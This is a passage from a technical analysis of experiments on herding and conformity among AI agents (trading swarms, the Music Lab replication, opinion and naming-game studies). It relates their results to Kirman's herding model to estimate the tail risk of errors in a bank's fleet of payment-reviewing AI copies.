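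Waiting times provide a second check. In his earlier paper, Wagner measured the time between large moves of the DAX and compared it with what would be expected if days were independent. For moves of at least ordinary size, short and long waits were more common than expected, and waits near the average were less common. A fleet that goes through bad spells should show the same pattern, but so would a fleet whose copies never see one another's verdicts, if new types of fraud arrive in waves.

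## Measuring whether AI agents copy one another

An experimenter can test whether AI agents copy one another by controlling what each agent sees. Some agents work without seeing the others' choices, and their agreement shows how much would occur without copying. Other agents see the choices that earlier agents in their group made, so an early lead that arose by chance can grow. Running several such groups from the same starting point shows how much of the outcome is due to chance.

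### Agreement without communication

In *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*, Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 200 AI trading agents for seven trading days in October 2026, each with its own simulated account of $100,000. They used four models, with five groups of ten agents on each. One group per model was isolated, and the agents in the other four could read their groupmates' posts or notes. All 50 agents on the model Opus 5.5 bought the semiconductor stock TSM, and five of the isolated ones bought it at the same price in the same second. Someone who watched only the connected groups would probably have called this herding, but the isolated agents bought the same stock without reading one another's posts or notes.

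Two of the four models converged beyond this baseline. In the isolated DeepSeek V4 Pro group, pairs of agents had on average 14% of their money in the same stocks, excluding an index fund that many of them held, compared with 30% to 40% in the connected groups. For Grok 4.6, the overlap was 8% in isolation and 20% to 44% in the three groups with message boards. It was only 11% in the Grok group with shared notes, where at least five agents wrote that they were avoiding crowded stocks or would not copy their peers. Each combination of model and channel had only one group, so some of these differences may be due to chance events in a group's history.

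Randomness in the agents' starting order gave cleaner evidence. Each morning a queue set that order, which determined whether an agent saw a groupmate's latest post before it traded. Seeing the post made the agent 6.8 percentage points more likely to reuse an eight-word phrase from it. The estimated effect on that morning's trades was 2.4 points (95% interval −4.1 to 9.3), so it could be zero. Three trading rules did spread through groups, but each took one to four trading days to reach nearly every member.

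A bank could run the same test by randomly delaying new log entries for some copies of the model. It would have to compare verdicts over several days, because copied phrases appear sooner than copied decisions and may not lead to them.

### The Music Lab experiment with AI agents

One large experiment on copying among AI agents repeats the Music Lab experiment of 2006, in which Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let thousands of people download songs by unknown bands. Some of these people were split into eight "worlds" and saw how often others in their own world had downloaded each song. Different songs became hits in different worlds.

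Hashemi and colleagues replaced the people with agents on 13 language models. Each agent played a person with a given age, gender, country and taste in music. It saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. For every model there were 17 worlds:

- One independent world had 1,440 agents, who saw no counts.
- Eight worlds with weak influence had 720 agents each, who saw how many recommendations each song had so far, with the titles in random order.
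- Eight worlds with strong influence had 720 agents each, who saw the same counts with the most recommended songs listed first.

This makes 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in total. The agents acted one after another, and each recommendation changed the count the next agent saw.

The first outcome measure is how far a world's recommendations moved away from independent judgement. If p(i) is song i's share of all recommendations in a world with counts and q(i) is its share in the independent world, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

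D = Σ p(i) × log(p(i)/q(i)), summed over the 48 songs.

The divergence is zero if the shares are the same and grows as they move apart. All 13 models diverged under both kinds of influence. On average, their divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence. Models that don't reason step by step before answering diverged 2.4 times as far as reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. GPT-5, a reasoning model, came close to the human figure under strong influence, while the small Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far.

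The second measure is unpredictability, the average difference in a song's share between two worlds with the same model and the same songs. Under strong influence it averaged 0.0239 across the 13 models, compared with 0.0028 between random halves of the independent world. Multiplying these figures by 24, half the number of songs, gives the share of one world's recommendations that would have to go to different songs for it to match another. That share is about 57% under strong influence, compared with 7% without influence. Under strong influence, it is about 37% for reasoning models and 70% for the others. Models without reasoning were more than twice as unpredictable as people. Reasoning models were slightly more unpredictable than people on average, although three of the five were slightly less so under strong influence.

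More capable models copied less. Hashemi and colleagues compared the results with each model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. The rank correlation between score and divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence. The rank correlation between score and unpredictability, measured relative to the independent world, was about −0.7 under both. The data can't separate the effect of capability from that of reasoning, because the reasoning models scored 32 on average and the others 11. Newer models can still copy, as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.6 did in the trading experiment.

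### Early leads that last

Human listeners partly corrected their early mistakes. Hashemi and colleagues split each world's history in half and compared song popularity in each half with the independent ranking. The correlation rose from the first half to the second in 15 of 16 human worlds. On average, it rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. The correlation rose in some AI worlds and fell in others, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero.

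The choices of the first 30 agents show the same difference. The table shows how two possible predictors each correlate with songs' shares in the worlds with counts.

| Predictor of a song's share | People | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its share in the independent world, weak influence | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Its share in the independent world, strong influence | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
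| Its share among the first 30 agents, weak influence | 0.32 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Its share among the first 30 agents, strong influence | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

The most extreme case was Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, where the first 30 agents' choices predicted the later agents' choices almost perfectly (0.998) and the songs' independent appeal hardly mattered (0.118).

Hashemi and colleagues treat the human figures as only a rough benchmark. People heard real recordings, chose how many to sample and downloaded what they liked, while the agents read lyrics, always sampled four songs and made recommendations. Under weak influence, people saw the songs in a grid and the agents saw a list. People also tend to pick whatever is at the top of a list, even when the order is random, and most of the models did this much less. Some of the human herding under strong influence may therefore come from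 this habit, in which case the gap between people and AI agents is larger than measured. Settling this would take a human experiment with the same songs and screens, though comparisons between models don't have this problem.

The results also depend on how many songs each agent can read. When agents could read 12 songs instead of four, average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75. Sampling the models' answers less randomly didn't reduce the divergence.

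The main difficulty in applying this experiment to a fleet is that its counts never expire. Each agent acts once, and its recommendation stays on display until the end. If agents copied in proportion to the counts, each world would work like the urn that gives the long-run distribution of Kirman's model, where every ball drawn adds another of its kind. The shares in such an urn settle at a random value. In a rolling log, which shows only the latest verdicts, old choices would drop out, so the shares could keep changing. A bank therefore can't infer from the lack of self-correction among 720 agents how long a fleet with a rolling log would stay in a bad state.

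### Communities that exchange arguments

Agents in a fleet may also change their minds repeatedly and explain their verdicts to one another. *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) simulated more than 10,000 such communities, most with 32 agents on one of four small models. Each community discussed a question with two possible answers, either a competition mathematics problem or a political statement to agree or disagree with. Over eight rounds, the agents sent one another short messages and then voted again. Each agent's instructions specified which neighbours it tended to agree with ("friendly") and which it tended to disagree with ("unfriendly").

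El and colleagues then fitted a formula from the physics of magnets to the votes. If the two answers count as +1 and −1, an agent's chance of voting +1 in the next round is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−h)), where h = F × (sum of friendly neighbours' votes) + U × (sum of unfriendly neighbours' votes) + g.

F and U measure the strength of influence, and g is the agent's own leaning on the question. This logistic curve has the same S-shape as the hyperbolic tangent that other researchers have fitted to the choices of AI agents. F was between 0.99 and 3.03 for every model and type of question. U was never above 0.73 but was positive in six of the eight cases, so even unfriendly neighbours usually pulled agents somewhat towards their own answers. The clear exception was GPT-4o-mini on political statements, where U was −0.47 and unfriendly neighbours pushed agents the other way.

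The formula predicted votes on new questions fairly well. It scored 75% to 86% when predicting one round ahead, on a scale where always predicting "no change" scores 50%. It scored 61% to 77% when predicting all eight rounds from the initial votes, compared with 53% to 65% for assuming that no agent ever changed its vote. Its one-round predictions were about as good in a mixed community of 64 agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

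The agents' conviction grew in every setting. El and colleagues measured it by asking each agent for five votes per round and checking how consistent the votes were. In most communities, the agents wavered at first but ended up sure, usually on the same side. The fitted values show that random changes of vote were too rare to keep a community undecided, and that unfriendly neighbours had too little influence to keep it split into two camps.

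Whether copying helped depended on the question. In mathematics, majorities in all four models switched from the wrong answer to the correct one more often than the reverse. Neighbours with the correct answer had more influence. For GPT-4o-mini, the pull of a friendly neighbour was 3.22 if its answer was correct and 2.91 if it was wrong. On political statements, three of the four models drifted towards the political right as the agents talked. Copying among payment reviewers could likewise spread either a correct verdict or a shared bias.

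The difference between 3.22 and 2.91 also matters for Kirman's model, which requires both states to recruit equally well. These figures are in different units from the recruiting advantage in the running example, but an advantage of 10% there was enough to remove nearly all the checkers.

These experiments probably overstate how easily AI agents influence one another in ordinary work. El and colleagues kept only the questions on which the agents' initial answers varied most, because otherwise there would have been little to observe. They also asked the agents to answer from intuition, without working through the questions. An AI agent that reviews payments by examining clear evidence should be harder to sway.

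When El and colleagues ran the same community on the same question four times, the runs often ended differently. The fitted formula could not predict the outcome of a given run, but it matched the frequency of each type of outcome to within about three to five percentage points on average. This is encouraging for risk estimates, which depend on the distribution of outcomes rather than the outcome for one fleet.

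### Influence from one neighbour and from a group

Since the herding rate b concerns a single pair of copies, we can measure it by showing an agent one peer's opinion. Yang (2026) did this for five models in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*. Each agent gave an opinion between 0 and 100, saw a peer's opinion and then updated its own. Yang varied the peer's opinion and fitted a straight line to the agent's answers. The slope, called the coupling gain, is 0 if the agent ignores its peer and 1 if it fully adopts the peer's opinion.

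The gain ranged from 0.15 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.43 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and rewording the prompt hardly changed it. It was also nearly the same whether the agents saw a neighbour's opinion or an impersonal figure. In one comparison, DeepSeek's gain was 0.47 for the opinion and 0.50 for the figure, and Claude's was 0.11 and 0.09. The agents treated the neighbour's opinion as one more piece of evidence, so removing the copies' names from a bank's log probably wouldn't stop the copying.

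Yang then measured how far an agent shifts towards a group's views when the group states them in ordinary sentences, and let groups of six agents talk for four rounds.

| Model | Gain from one neighbour's number | Pull of a group's written views | Groups of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.43 | 0.01 or less | Stayed split |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 0.28 | 0.01 or less | Stayed split |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.25 | 0.01 or less | Stayed split |
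| GPT-5.5 | 0.18 | 0.21 | Converged |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.15 | 0.22 | Converged |

The simple measurement ranked the models in the wrong order, since the two that moved least towards a single number were the only ones whose groups converged. Across 16 models, the group measurement predicted how far apart the opinions ended, with a correlation of −0.70. Mixtral-8x22B was an exception, because it moved towards the group's opinion in the test but stayed split in discussion.

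This is a problem for Kirman's rule, in which the influence of many followers is b times their number. Yang proves that in any model where influences add up, an agent that responds to one neighbour must respond at least as much to several who agree. DeepSeek's results don't fit this, but the evidence is only suggestive. The single neighbour gave a number, whereas the group gave arguments, and the negative relation between the two measurements across 15 models could be chance (p = 0.07). When neighbours gave only numbers, a group of five influenced the less responsive models about three times as much as one neighbour did, which is consistent with an additive rule. In any case, a bank should measure b using the log its copies will read, with many entries in it.

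### When apparent consensus is real

A group can also end in agreement because every agent returns to an opinion that the model already had. Yang's test for this starts several groups at different average opinions and compares where they end. If each agent is partly drawn back to the model's own opinion p, the final average is

final average = (1 − κ) × initial average + κ × p,

where κ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how strongly the group returns to p. When the final averages are plotted against the initial ones, a slope near 1 means that the agents averaged their views. A slope near 0 means that they ended at p wherever they started.

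On debatable topics such as remote work and nuclear power, groups on all four models averaged their opinions, ending within about one point of their initial average. On the claim that the Earth is flat, groups on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 ended 46 points lower than they started, while groups on Gemini 3.5 Flash still averaged. Opinions can't fall below zero, which might have distorted these results, so Yang also used facts with answers in the middle of the scale. Asked how much of the Earth's surface is water, groups on Qwen3.7 Max ended near 71% whether they started at 15% or 90%. An earlier study by Chuang and colleagues attributed consensus among AI agents to a built-in tendency towards accuracy. Yang's results suggest that the study conflated averaging on open questions with a shared prior opinion on settled ones.

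The test needs care with a two-state fleet. In Kirman's model, recruitment cancels out on average, so the slope after t days is e^(−(a1 + a2)t), whatever the value of b. In the running example, the slope would be 0.90 after ten days and 0.03 after a year, with or without copying. The amount of variation among repeated runs from the same start reveals copying in such a fleet.

### Where averaging models fail

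Classical theories of consensus assume that each agent moves to a weighted average of its own opinion and its neighbours' opinions. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, tested this in 73,080 short exchanges with eight open models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Dhayalkar wrote a preset estimate of the probability that a claim was true into the chat history, as if the model had already given it, then showed the model a peer's estimate and asked for an updated one. The claims included facts, popular myths and open questions. Dhayalkar calculated the weight given to the peer as

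weight = (new estimate − old estimate) / (peer's estimate − old estimate).

If an agent averages its own estimate with its peer's, the weight on the peer's estimate must lie between 0 and 1. Where the two estimates clearly differed, 5% to 24% of the weights were negative, depending on the model, which means that the agent moved away from its peer. In 22% to 68% of the exchanges, the new estimate lay outside the range between the two old ones. Much of this was not a response to the peer, since the models also moved away from the preset estimate when they were only asked to reconsider. If only moves against that drift are counted, the share is 4% to 38%.

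Averaging also requires that an exchange leave the two agents' average unchanged. In these exchanges, that average shifted by 7 to 25 percentage points on average, and small shifts in one direction add up. Groups of 12 real agents on Qwen2.5-7B ended with a 73% average probability for myths, while groups on Llama-3.1-8B ended at 14%. Kirman's rule similarly assumes that recruitment in the two directions cancels out. The shifts alone don't refute this assumption, because a model's drift without persuasion belongs in the spontaneous rates, but they show that a bank has to measure the two directions of recruitment separately instead of assuming that they match.

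To study larger populations, Dhayalkar fitted a rule to the measurements and used it to simulate 10,000 agents for 30 rounds on 27 networks. The network's connectivity explained almost none of the variation in the final average opinion. For four of the eight models, the simulated populations came to accept myths on every network. The wording of messages mattered much more than connectivity. For Qwen2.5-3B, changing the style alone between neutral, assertive, hedged and wordy moved the final average by 43 points in a typical setting.

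The title of the paper overstates the result about networks. Classical theory, too, predicts that connectivity has no effect on the final average when influence is balanced, and uses connectivity to predict how fast a group agrees. In every simulated network, each agent also heard from only one neighbour per round, which limited the effect of extra connections. In the groups of 12 real agents, changing the network moved the final estimate for myths by up to 11 points, while changing the model moved it by up to 82.

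Dhayalkar also added stubborn agents, whose estimate was fixed at 95%. Making 10% of the agents stubborn moved the final average by at most 15 points, whereas in models of human opinion a committed minority can often win over the rest. The share of runs that reached consensus fell from 91% to 17% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 100% to zero for Llama-3.1-8B. Some of this fall may come from the definition of consensus, which was a standard deviation below 0.12. If 90% of the agents agreed exactly on 50% and the other 10% stayed at 95%, the standard deviation would already be 0.135.

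Kirman's rule predicts a much stronger effect. In the running example, two copies that always check would bring followers back to checking as often as spontaneous switching does, because 2b equals a2. This prediction assumes that every copy sees every other copy, which Dhayalkar's agents do not, so it needs a separate test before a bank relies on it.

### From these experiments to the model's rates

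These experiments show that AI agents copy one another, that some models copy several times as much as others, and that the amount depends on what the agents see. For example, in *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026), the agents' responses showed no detectable dependence on population size when a report gave the number of peers who had made a choice. When the report gave the percentage instead, the responses of both model families tested depended on population size. A value of b measured with one log format may therefore be wrong for another.

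Parallel populations could in principle even give the tail index. In Kirman's model, the spread between fleets that have run long enough gives the pairwise correlation ρ. If p is the average share following and the square-root law holds, then

tail index = 2 × (1 − p) × (1/ρ − 1).

With p = 95% and ρ = 1/41, this gives 4, as it should. Doubling the correlation would give about 2, and halving it would give about 8. Hashemi and colleagues used eight worlds for each condition, which is far too few for this purpose. In the running example, the estimated variance between eight fleets would have a standard error of about 75%, and reducing that error to 10% would take about 420 fleets. Each fleet would have to run for about five months before the correlation reached 95% of its final value.

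None of the experiments lasted long enough to estimate the rates from switching either. If 32 agents stayed unanimous for eight rounds, that would only show that a2 was probably below 1.2% per round, which is compatible with almost any tail index. Longer experiments often stop once the agents agree. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 24 agents choose among meaningless labels for up to 60 rounds, and measured which label won and how long agreement took, but not how long it lasted. When models of different strength shared a population, the label that the strongest one started with won most often. A bank that introduces a new model gradually would run such a mixture for a while, and the two versions might then recruit each other at unequal rates.

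There is little evidence of groups leaving a consensus once they reach it. In *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (2026), groups of ten agents on Qwen2.5-14B reached agreement in all 72 runs of one type and later broke it in all 72. Only 31 runs ended in agreement, and none stayed in agreement throughout the last 20 rounds. Kirman's model predicts such departures, but estimating a2 from them would require knowing which agent left first, what it had just read, and how often groups break agreement over hundreds of rounds.

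## Checking the effect of fleet size and of the shape of the response

The most serious technical objection to using Kirman's model for AI agents is that its fat tails may disappear in a large fleet. The running example has 1,000 copies and a fixed herding rate b, but b may not stay the same when the bank adds copies. Real copies may also respond more than proportionally to a majority. In that case the fleet changes little for long periods instead of fluctuating continually, with rare shifts that spread to nearly every copy.

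### Why herding weakens as the fleet grows

Suppose each copy reconsiders its state r times a day. With a fixed probability ε it decides independently, and otherwise it copies the current state of one randomly chosen other copy. Its spontaneous rates then add up to a1 + a2 = rε. It copies others r(1 − ε) times a day, but there are N − 1 of them, so the herding rate for any one pair is only b = r(1 − ε)/(N − 1). For a large fleet this gives

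(a1 + a2)/b = εN/(1 − ε),

and the pairwise correlation b/(a1 + a2 + b) becomes

ρ = 1/(1 + εN/(1 − ε)).

The table shows the result for ε = 1%, which means that 99% of all decisions are imitation.

| Copies | (a1 + a2)/b | Pairwise correlation | Independent copies with the same spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.01 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 10.1 | 0.09 | 11 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,101 | 0.0001 | 10,000 |

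The copies behave identically in all three rows. If we trace a copy's state back from copy to copy, we reach an independent decision after about 100 steps on average. If we trace two copies back in a fleet of 100, the two lines have an even chance of meeting before either reaches an independent decision. In a fleet of a million they almost never meet, so the two states come from different independent decisions. A large fleet therefore fluctuates about as much as εN independent copies would.

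In the running example, ε is 3.8%. If the bank expands the fleet to 100,000 copies and ε stays the same, a2/b rises from 2 to 200 and the tail index from 4 to 400. A Student t distribution with an index of 400 is almost a bell curve. A fluctuation beyond five standard deviations would happen about once in 3,400 years, instead of once in 470 days. The standard deviation of the share of checkers would fall from 3.5 to 0.35 percentage points, so a day with under 1% checking would be more than 11 standard deviations below the average of 5%.

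A bank that extrapolated from a small pilot would err in the other direction and greatly overestimate the risk to the full fleet. With 100 copies and the same ε, a2/b is 0.2, and about half the time no copy would check at all.

### Populations that keep fluctuating at any size

Economists found this problem when they added traders to their simulated markets and the fat tails and volatility clusters faded. In one well-known model, this happened beyond several thousand traders. Alfarano, Lux and Wagner (2005), in *Time-Variation of Higher Moments in a Financial Market with Heterogeneous Agents*, traced the effect to a small detail of the herding rule. The distribution of returns approaches a bell curve as the market grows if recruitment depends on the fraction of agents in the other state, but the results are the same for any number of traders if recruitment depends on the number of agents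 in that state, as in the running example.

They also defined a critical size, above which the crowd no longer spends most of its time near one extreme. In the running example, where a2/b equals 1, the corresponding size is 500 copies. Their model had only optimists and pessimists, who switched between the two groups at equal rates, and it produced no true power law even in small markets. It therefore confirms that the fat tails fade, but it doesn't test the formula for the tail index.

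*Switching Rates and the Asymptotic Behavior of Herding Models* (Irle, Kauschke and colleagues, 2010) proves both results for unequal spontaneous rates. With recruitment by fraction, the mix of a very large population follows a fixed path towards its long-run average, plus bell-curve noise that shrinks as 1/√N. With recruitment by number, the random swings persist, but the total number of switches per day grows as N² instead of N. In a fleet of 100,000 copies with b still at 0.00025 per day, followers would recruit a checker after about an hour, compared with four days in the fleet of 1,000.

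That could happen if the software prompted every copy to reconsider whenever another copy recorded a verdict, because a larger fleet would then produce more prompts. If copies instead consult the log once per payment, the number of consultations doesn't depend on fleet size, and recruitment by fraction is the better description.

The network of connections matters as well. Alfarano and Milaković (2007), in *Should Network Structure Matter in Agent-Based Finance?*, let each agent respond only to its neighbours, with a fixed strength λ per neighbour. If a is the spontaneous rate in each direction and D the average number of neighbours, the ratio that plays the part of a/b is

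aN/(λD).

The swings persist as N grows only if D grows in proportion to N. Alfarano and Milaković simulated populations of up to about 5,000 agents on four kinds of network. As the population grew, the swings shrank on regular lattices, "small-world" networks with a few shortcuts and "scale-free" networks with a few highly connected hubs. They kept their size only on random networks in which every pair of agents had the same fixed chance of a link.

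A shared log connects every copy to every other, but that isn't enough for the result to apply. The result also requires λ to stay constant, which means that a copy with ten times as many neighbours imitates ten times as often. A copy that makes a fixed number of decisions a day can't do that, however many entries it reads.

Even in a fully connected population, the overall mix swings less if some agents ignore the others. In a simulation with 1,000 agents, replacing 1% of them with independent ones halved the variance of the mix, and replacing 5% cut it to a seventh. The effect depends on the number of independent agents rather than their share. If a fixed share of copies were independent, their number would grow with the fleet, and the swings would again shrink as the fleet grew.

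A hierarchy is a more realistic way to keep the swings from shrinking as the population grows. *A Note on Institutional Hierarchy and Volatility in Financial Markets* (Alfarano, Milaković and Raddant, 2011) models 500 fund managers who imitate one another, each with an average of 1,000 investors who copy the manager. Adding investors doesn't reduce the swings, because only the managers' interactions create them. The swings grow if some managers have many more followers than others. Adding managers does shrink the swings, unless the managers' connections grow too.

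A fleet of AI copies could easily have such a bottleneck. If 1,000 copies review payments as in the running example and 99,000 others each adopt the state of one of them, with the same number following each, the whole fleet has a tail index of 4. A short log that every copy reads can have the same effect. As in Hisakado and Mori's voting model, only the number of visible verdicts matters, so 100,000 copies that all see the same latest 1,000 verdicts could swing as widely as a fleet of 1,000. The swings would be briefer, because the larger fleet refills the log 100 times as fast.

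### When the response is not a straight line

All these results assume that a copy's chance of following rises linearly with the share of other copies that follow. *Universality of noise-induced transitions in nonlinear voter models* (Llabrés, San Miguel and Toral, 2025) explains why this assumption matters so much in large populations. In Kirman's model, the change from a mixed population to one that crowds at the extremes occurs only in finite populations. With a nonlinear response, this change becomes a phase transition that remains however many agents there are.

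A slight bend in the response is enough to produce two stable states. In one of the models they review, an agent switches with a probability equal to the share of agents in the other state, raised to a power α. The linear rule is α = 1, and a higher α means that small minorities recruit less than their share. If agents also decide independently with probability ε, without favouring either state, the formulas imply that a large population has two stable states once α − 1 exceeds roughly ε. In the running example ε is 3.8%, so α = 1.05 would be enough. An experimenter would need a lot of data to distinguish that curve from a straight line.

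### The response curves of nine language models

The bend in actual AI agents is much larger. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) measured how nine language models respond to a majority on 100 pairs of opposing options, such as gun control and gun rights, or cats and dogs. Most experiments used 50 agents running the same model. At each step, one randomly chosen agent saw a shuffled list of all the other agents' opinions and named the one it wanted to support. It had no memory, didn't see its own previous opinion, and wasn't told to agree with anyone.

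Let m be the share of agents with the first opinion minus the share with the second, so that m runs from −1 to 1. For almost all models and pairs, the chance that an agent chose the first opinion fitted the curve

P = ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]},

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The majority force β sets how steeply the agent responds to the majority. The bias h is the model's own preference, measured as an equivalent majority: a bias of 0.2 has the same effect as 20 extra percentage points of majority for the first opinion.

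When the majority force is strong and the bias is weak, a group can stay locked in the opinion that its own model is biased against. More than 60% of the pairs fell in this region for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and about 30% for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.

One such pair was "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups running Gemma 3 27B that started evenly split always moved to the first option. Of the groups that started with 70% on the second option, some ended on the first and others on the second. Nearly all groups that started with 90% on the second stayed there. On "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", the same model's bias was strong enough to bring every group to renewable energy from every starting split. Groups running Llama 3.1 8B, which has a weaker majority force, didn't lock in on the gender question either.

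De Marzo and colleagues then tested the predicted boundary. For each model they took 20 random pairs and ran ten groups per pair, each starting with 95% of agents on the disfavoured side. Groups stayed on that side if their pair was inside the region and returned to the model's preference if it was outside.

The S-shape also held at other group sizes, from 20 to 500 agents, in tests of three models on three pairs of opinions. As groups grew, the majority force stayed level or rose slightly and the bias tended to weaken, so larger groups are, if anything, easier to lock in. All five wordings of the prompt produced S-shaped curves, but the fitted values changed enough to move some pairs across the boundary.

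These results don't transfer directly to payment reviewers. The agents had only the list and their own leanings to go on, and they used little or no step-by-step reasoning. A copy that sees clear evidence of fraud has a strong bias on that payment, which makes lock-in less likely. The curves also describe which opinion an agent supports, whereas the running example needs the chance that a copy checks the payment.

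De Marzo and colleagues found that larger models within a family tended to follow the majority more, though the effect was strong in only one of three families. This seems to contradict the Music Lab experiment, in which more capable models copied less. The difference may be because the Music Lab agents could read the lyrics and judge the songs themselves, while a capable agent with no other information has good reason to use the list.

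### Why a steep response creates two stable states

On the scale from −1 to 1, the average of the agents' next choices is tanh[β(m + h)]. The group stops drifting when this equals the current majority:

m = tanh[β(m + h)].

In a model without bias (h = 0), an even split always solves the equation. Near an even split, tanh(βm) is almost equal to βm, so with β = 1.5 a majority of 2 points leads to new choices with an average majority of 3 points, and the majority grows. Because tanh never exceeds 1, the growth levels off, and the majority settles at m = 0.86, a split of 93% to 7%. The opposite split is equally stable. If β is below 1, every majority shrinks back to an even split.

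The number of agents doesn't appear in the equation, so both stable states remain when copies are added. In Kirman's model with a fixed ε, adding copies makes the extremes unlikely.

A bias weakens the disfavoured state and eventually removes it. This happens when the curve only just touches the line on which the next majority equals the current one. At that point its slope, β(1 − m²), equals 1, so the size of m is √(1 − 1/β). Putting this back into the equation gives the largest bias at which a group can stay locked in against its own preference:

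h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh √(1 − 1/β),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. The limit is 0.14 for β = 1.5, 0.27 for β = 2 and 0.43 for β = 3.

### How rarely a large fleet switches by chance

In a finite fleet, a run of unlikely choices can still carry the group from one stable state to the other. De Marzo and colleagues give no formula for how often, but the bookkeeping argument that produced Kirman's long-run distribution works here too. Without bias, the share of time with n of N agents on the first side is proportional to

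C(N, n) × e^(−2βn(N − n)/(N − 1)).

The first factor is higher for even splits, because there are more ways to arrange them, and the second is higher for large majorities. Both change exponentially with the size of the fleet. With β = 1.5, the second factor outweighs the first by a margin that grows tenfold for every 20 extra copies. The fleet has to pass through an even split to change sides, so the average wait for a change also grows tenfold. In the table, a round is the time in which each copy reconsiders once on average.

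| Copies (β = 1.5, no bias) | Average wait for a switch | At one round per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6,600 rounds | 5 days |
| 100 | 2 million rounds | 4 years |
| 200 | 2 × 10¹¹ rounds | 380,000 years |
| 1,000 | 2 × 10⁵¹ rounds | Practically never |

These waits are extremely sensitive to the shape of the curve. At β = 1.1, a fleet of 1,000 would switch about once every 40,000 rounds, or once a month. At β = 1.5 with a bias of 0.1, it would take about 300 million rounds, or 600 years, to leave the disfavoured state. No realistic measurement of β and h is precise enough to forecast spontaneous switches usefully.

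In a large fleet, an outside push will probably come first. De Marzo and colleagues simulated such a push by adding stubborn agents, which never change their opinion, to a group of 50 agents running Gemma 3 27B. On the gender question, 35 stubborn agents moved the group to the side the model disfavours, and the group stayed there after they were removed. On renewable energy, even 225 shifted the group only while they were present.

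The researchers also varied the number of stubborn agents step by step, from 30 on one side to 30 on the other and back. The group changed sides at a different point in each direction (hysteresis), so its opinion depended on its history even though the agents had no memory. The theory predicted the tipping points well on average across all models, and for some pairs fewer than 10% stubborn agents were enough to tip the group.

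For the bank, this would mean that fixing a fault may not undo its effect. Suppose a bad update makes most copies follow the log for an hour. If their response is steep, the fleet could keep following the log after the bank restores the old version. A fleet that obeys Kirman's rule would drift back to its usual mix, with a relaxation time of 100 days in the running example.

| | Kirman's model | Steep S-shaped response |
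|---|---|---|
| Typical history | Continual fluctuation, with bursts of large errors | Long calm, then a switch by nearly the whole fleet |
| Distribution of errors | Power-law tail, if the square-root loss rule holds | Two separate clusters, one for each stable state |
| More copies, with ε or β unchanged | Smaller swings and a thinner tail | Exponentially rarer spontaneous switches between the same two states |
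| After a temporary push | Gradual return to the average | Possibly no return |
| Use of past errors | They slowly reveal the tail index | They reveal almost nothing about the other state |

The last row matters most for risk estimates. A bank that fitted the 3/2 model to ten calm years of data from a locked-in fleet would find thin tails and no clusters, and it would learn nothing about how much damage a switch could do.

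### Groups that become predictable as they grow

Larger groups also become more predictable when agents meet in pairs and never see the whole population. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) had agents play a naming game. Two random agents each pick one of two words, gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters.

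To simulate large populations with little compute, Flint and colleagues recorded each of four models' word probabilities in all 1,365 possible memory states, then simulated agents that draw from these probabilities. Smaller runs with the actual models gave closely matching results. Across 11 word pairs, the chance that a group settled on its "strong" word rose with group size until the outcome was certain. Reaching certainty took only two agents for Llama 3.1 70B on "short" and "tall", but about 10,000 for the Qwen model QwQ-32B on "Black" and "White".

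The strong word wasn't always the one a single agent preferred. A lone Llama agent leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Testing one copy, or a pilot of 20, may therefore lead to the wrong prediction for the full fleet.

For many pairs, agreement on either word was stable, so the strong word won only because groups that started with no history were more likely to drift towards it. The simulations stopped once a group agreed, so they don't show how long agreement lasts. Large Llama populations were an exception for two pairs, as they never agreed on "old" or "young", or on "less" or "more".

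### Whether AI groups have a critical size

Earlier work by De Marzo and two colleagues suggested that very large groups can't agree. ScienceAlert reports that they let groups of agents choose between two meaningless options and found a limit of around 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, roughly 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 or more for GPT-4 Turbo. Groups on Claude 3.5 Sonnet still agreed at 1,000, the largest size tested. If such limits were general, a large enough fleet would be safe from lock-in.

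In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Igor Itkin (2026) argues that the limit comes from how agents read a long list, not from the dynamics of the group. Since the equation m = tanh(βm) doesn't contain N, a critical size can exist only if β falls below 1 as the list gets longer. Itkin measured β at different list lengths for six models. β fell for GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B, but stayed at about 1.9 for DeepSeek's chat model. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 identified the majority perfectly at every length.

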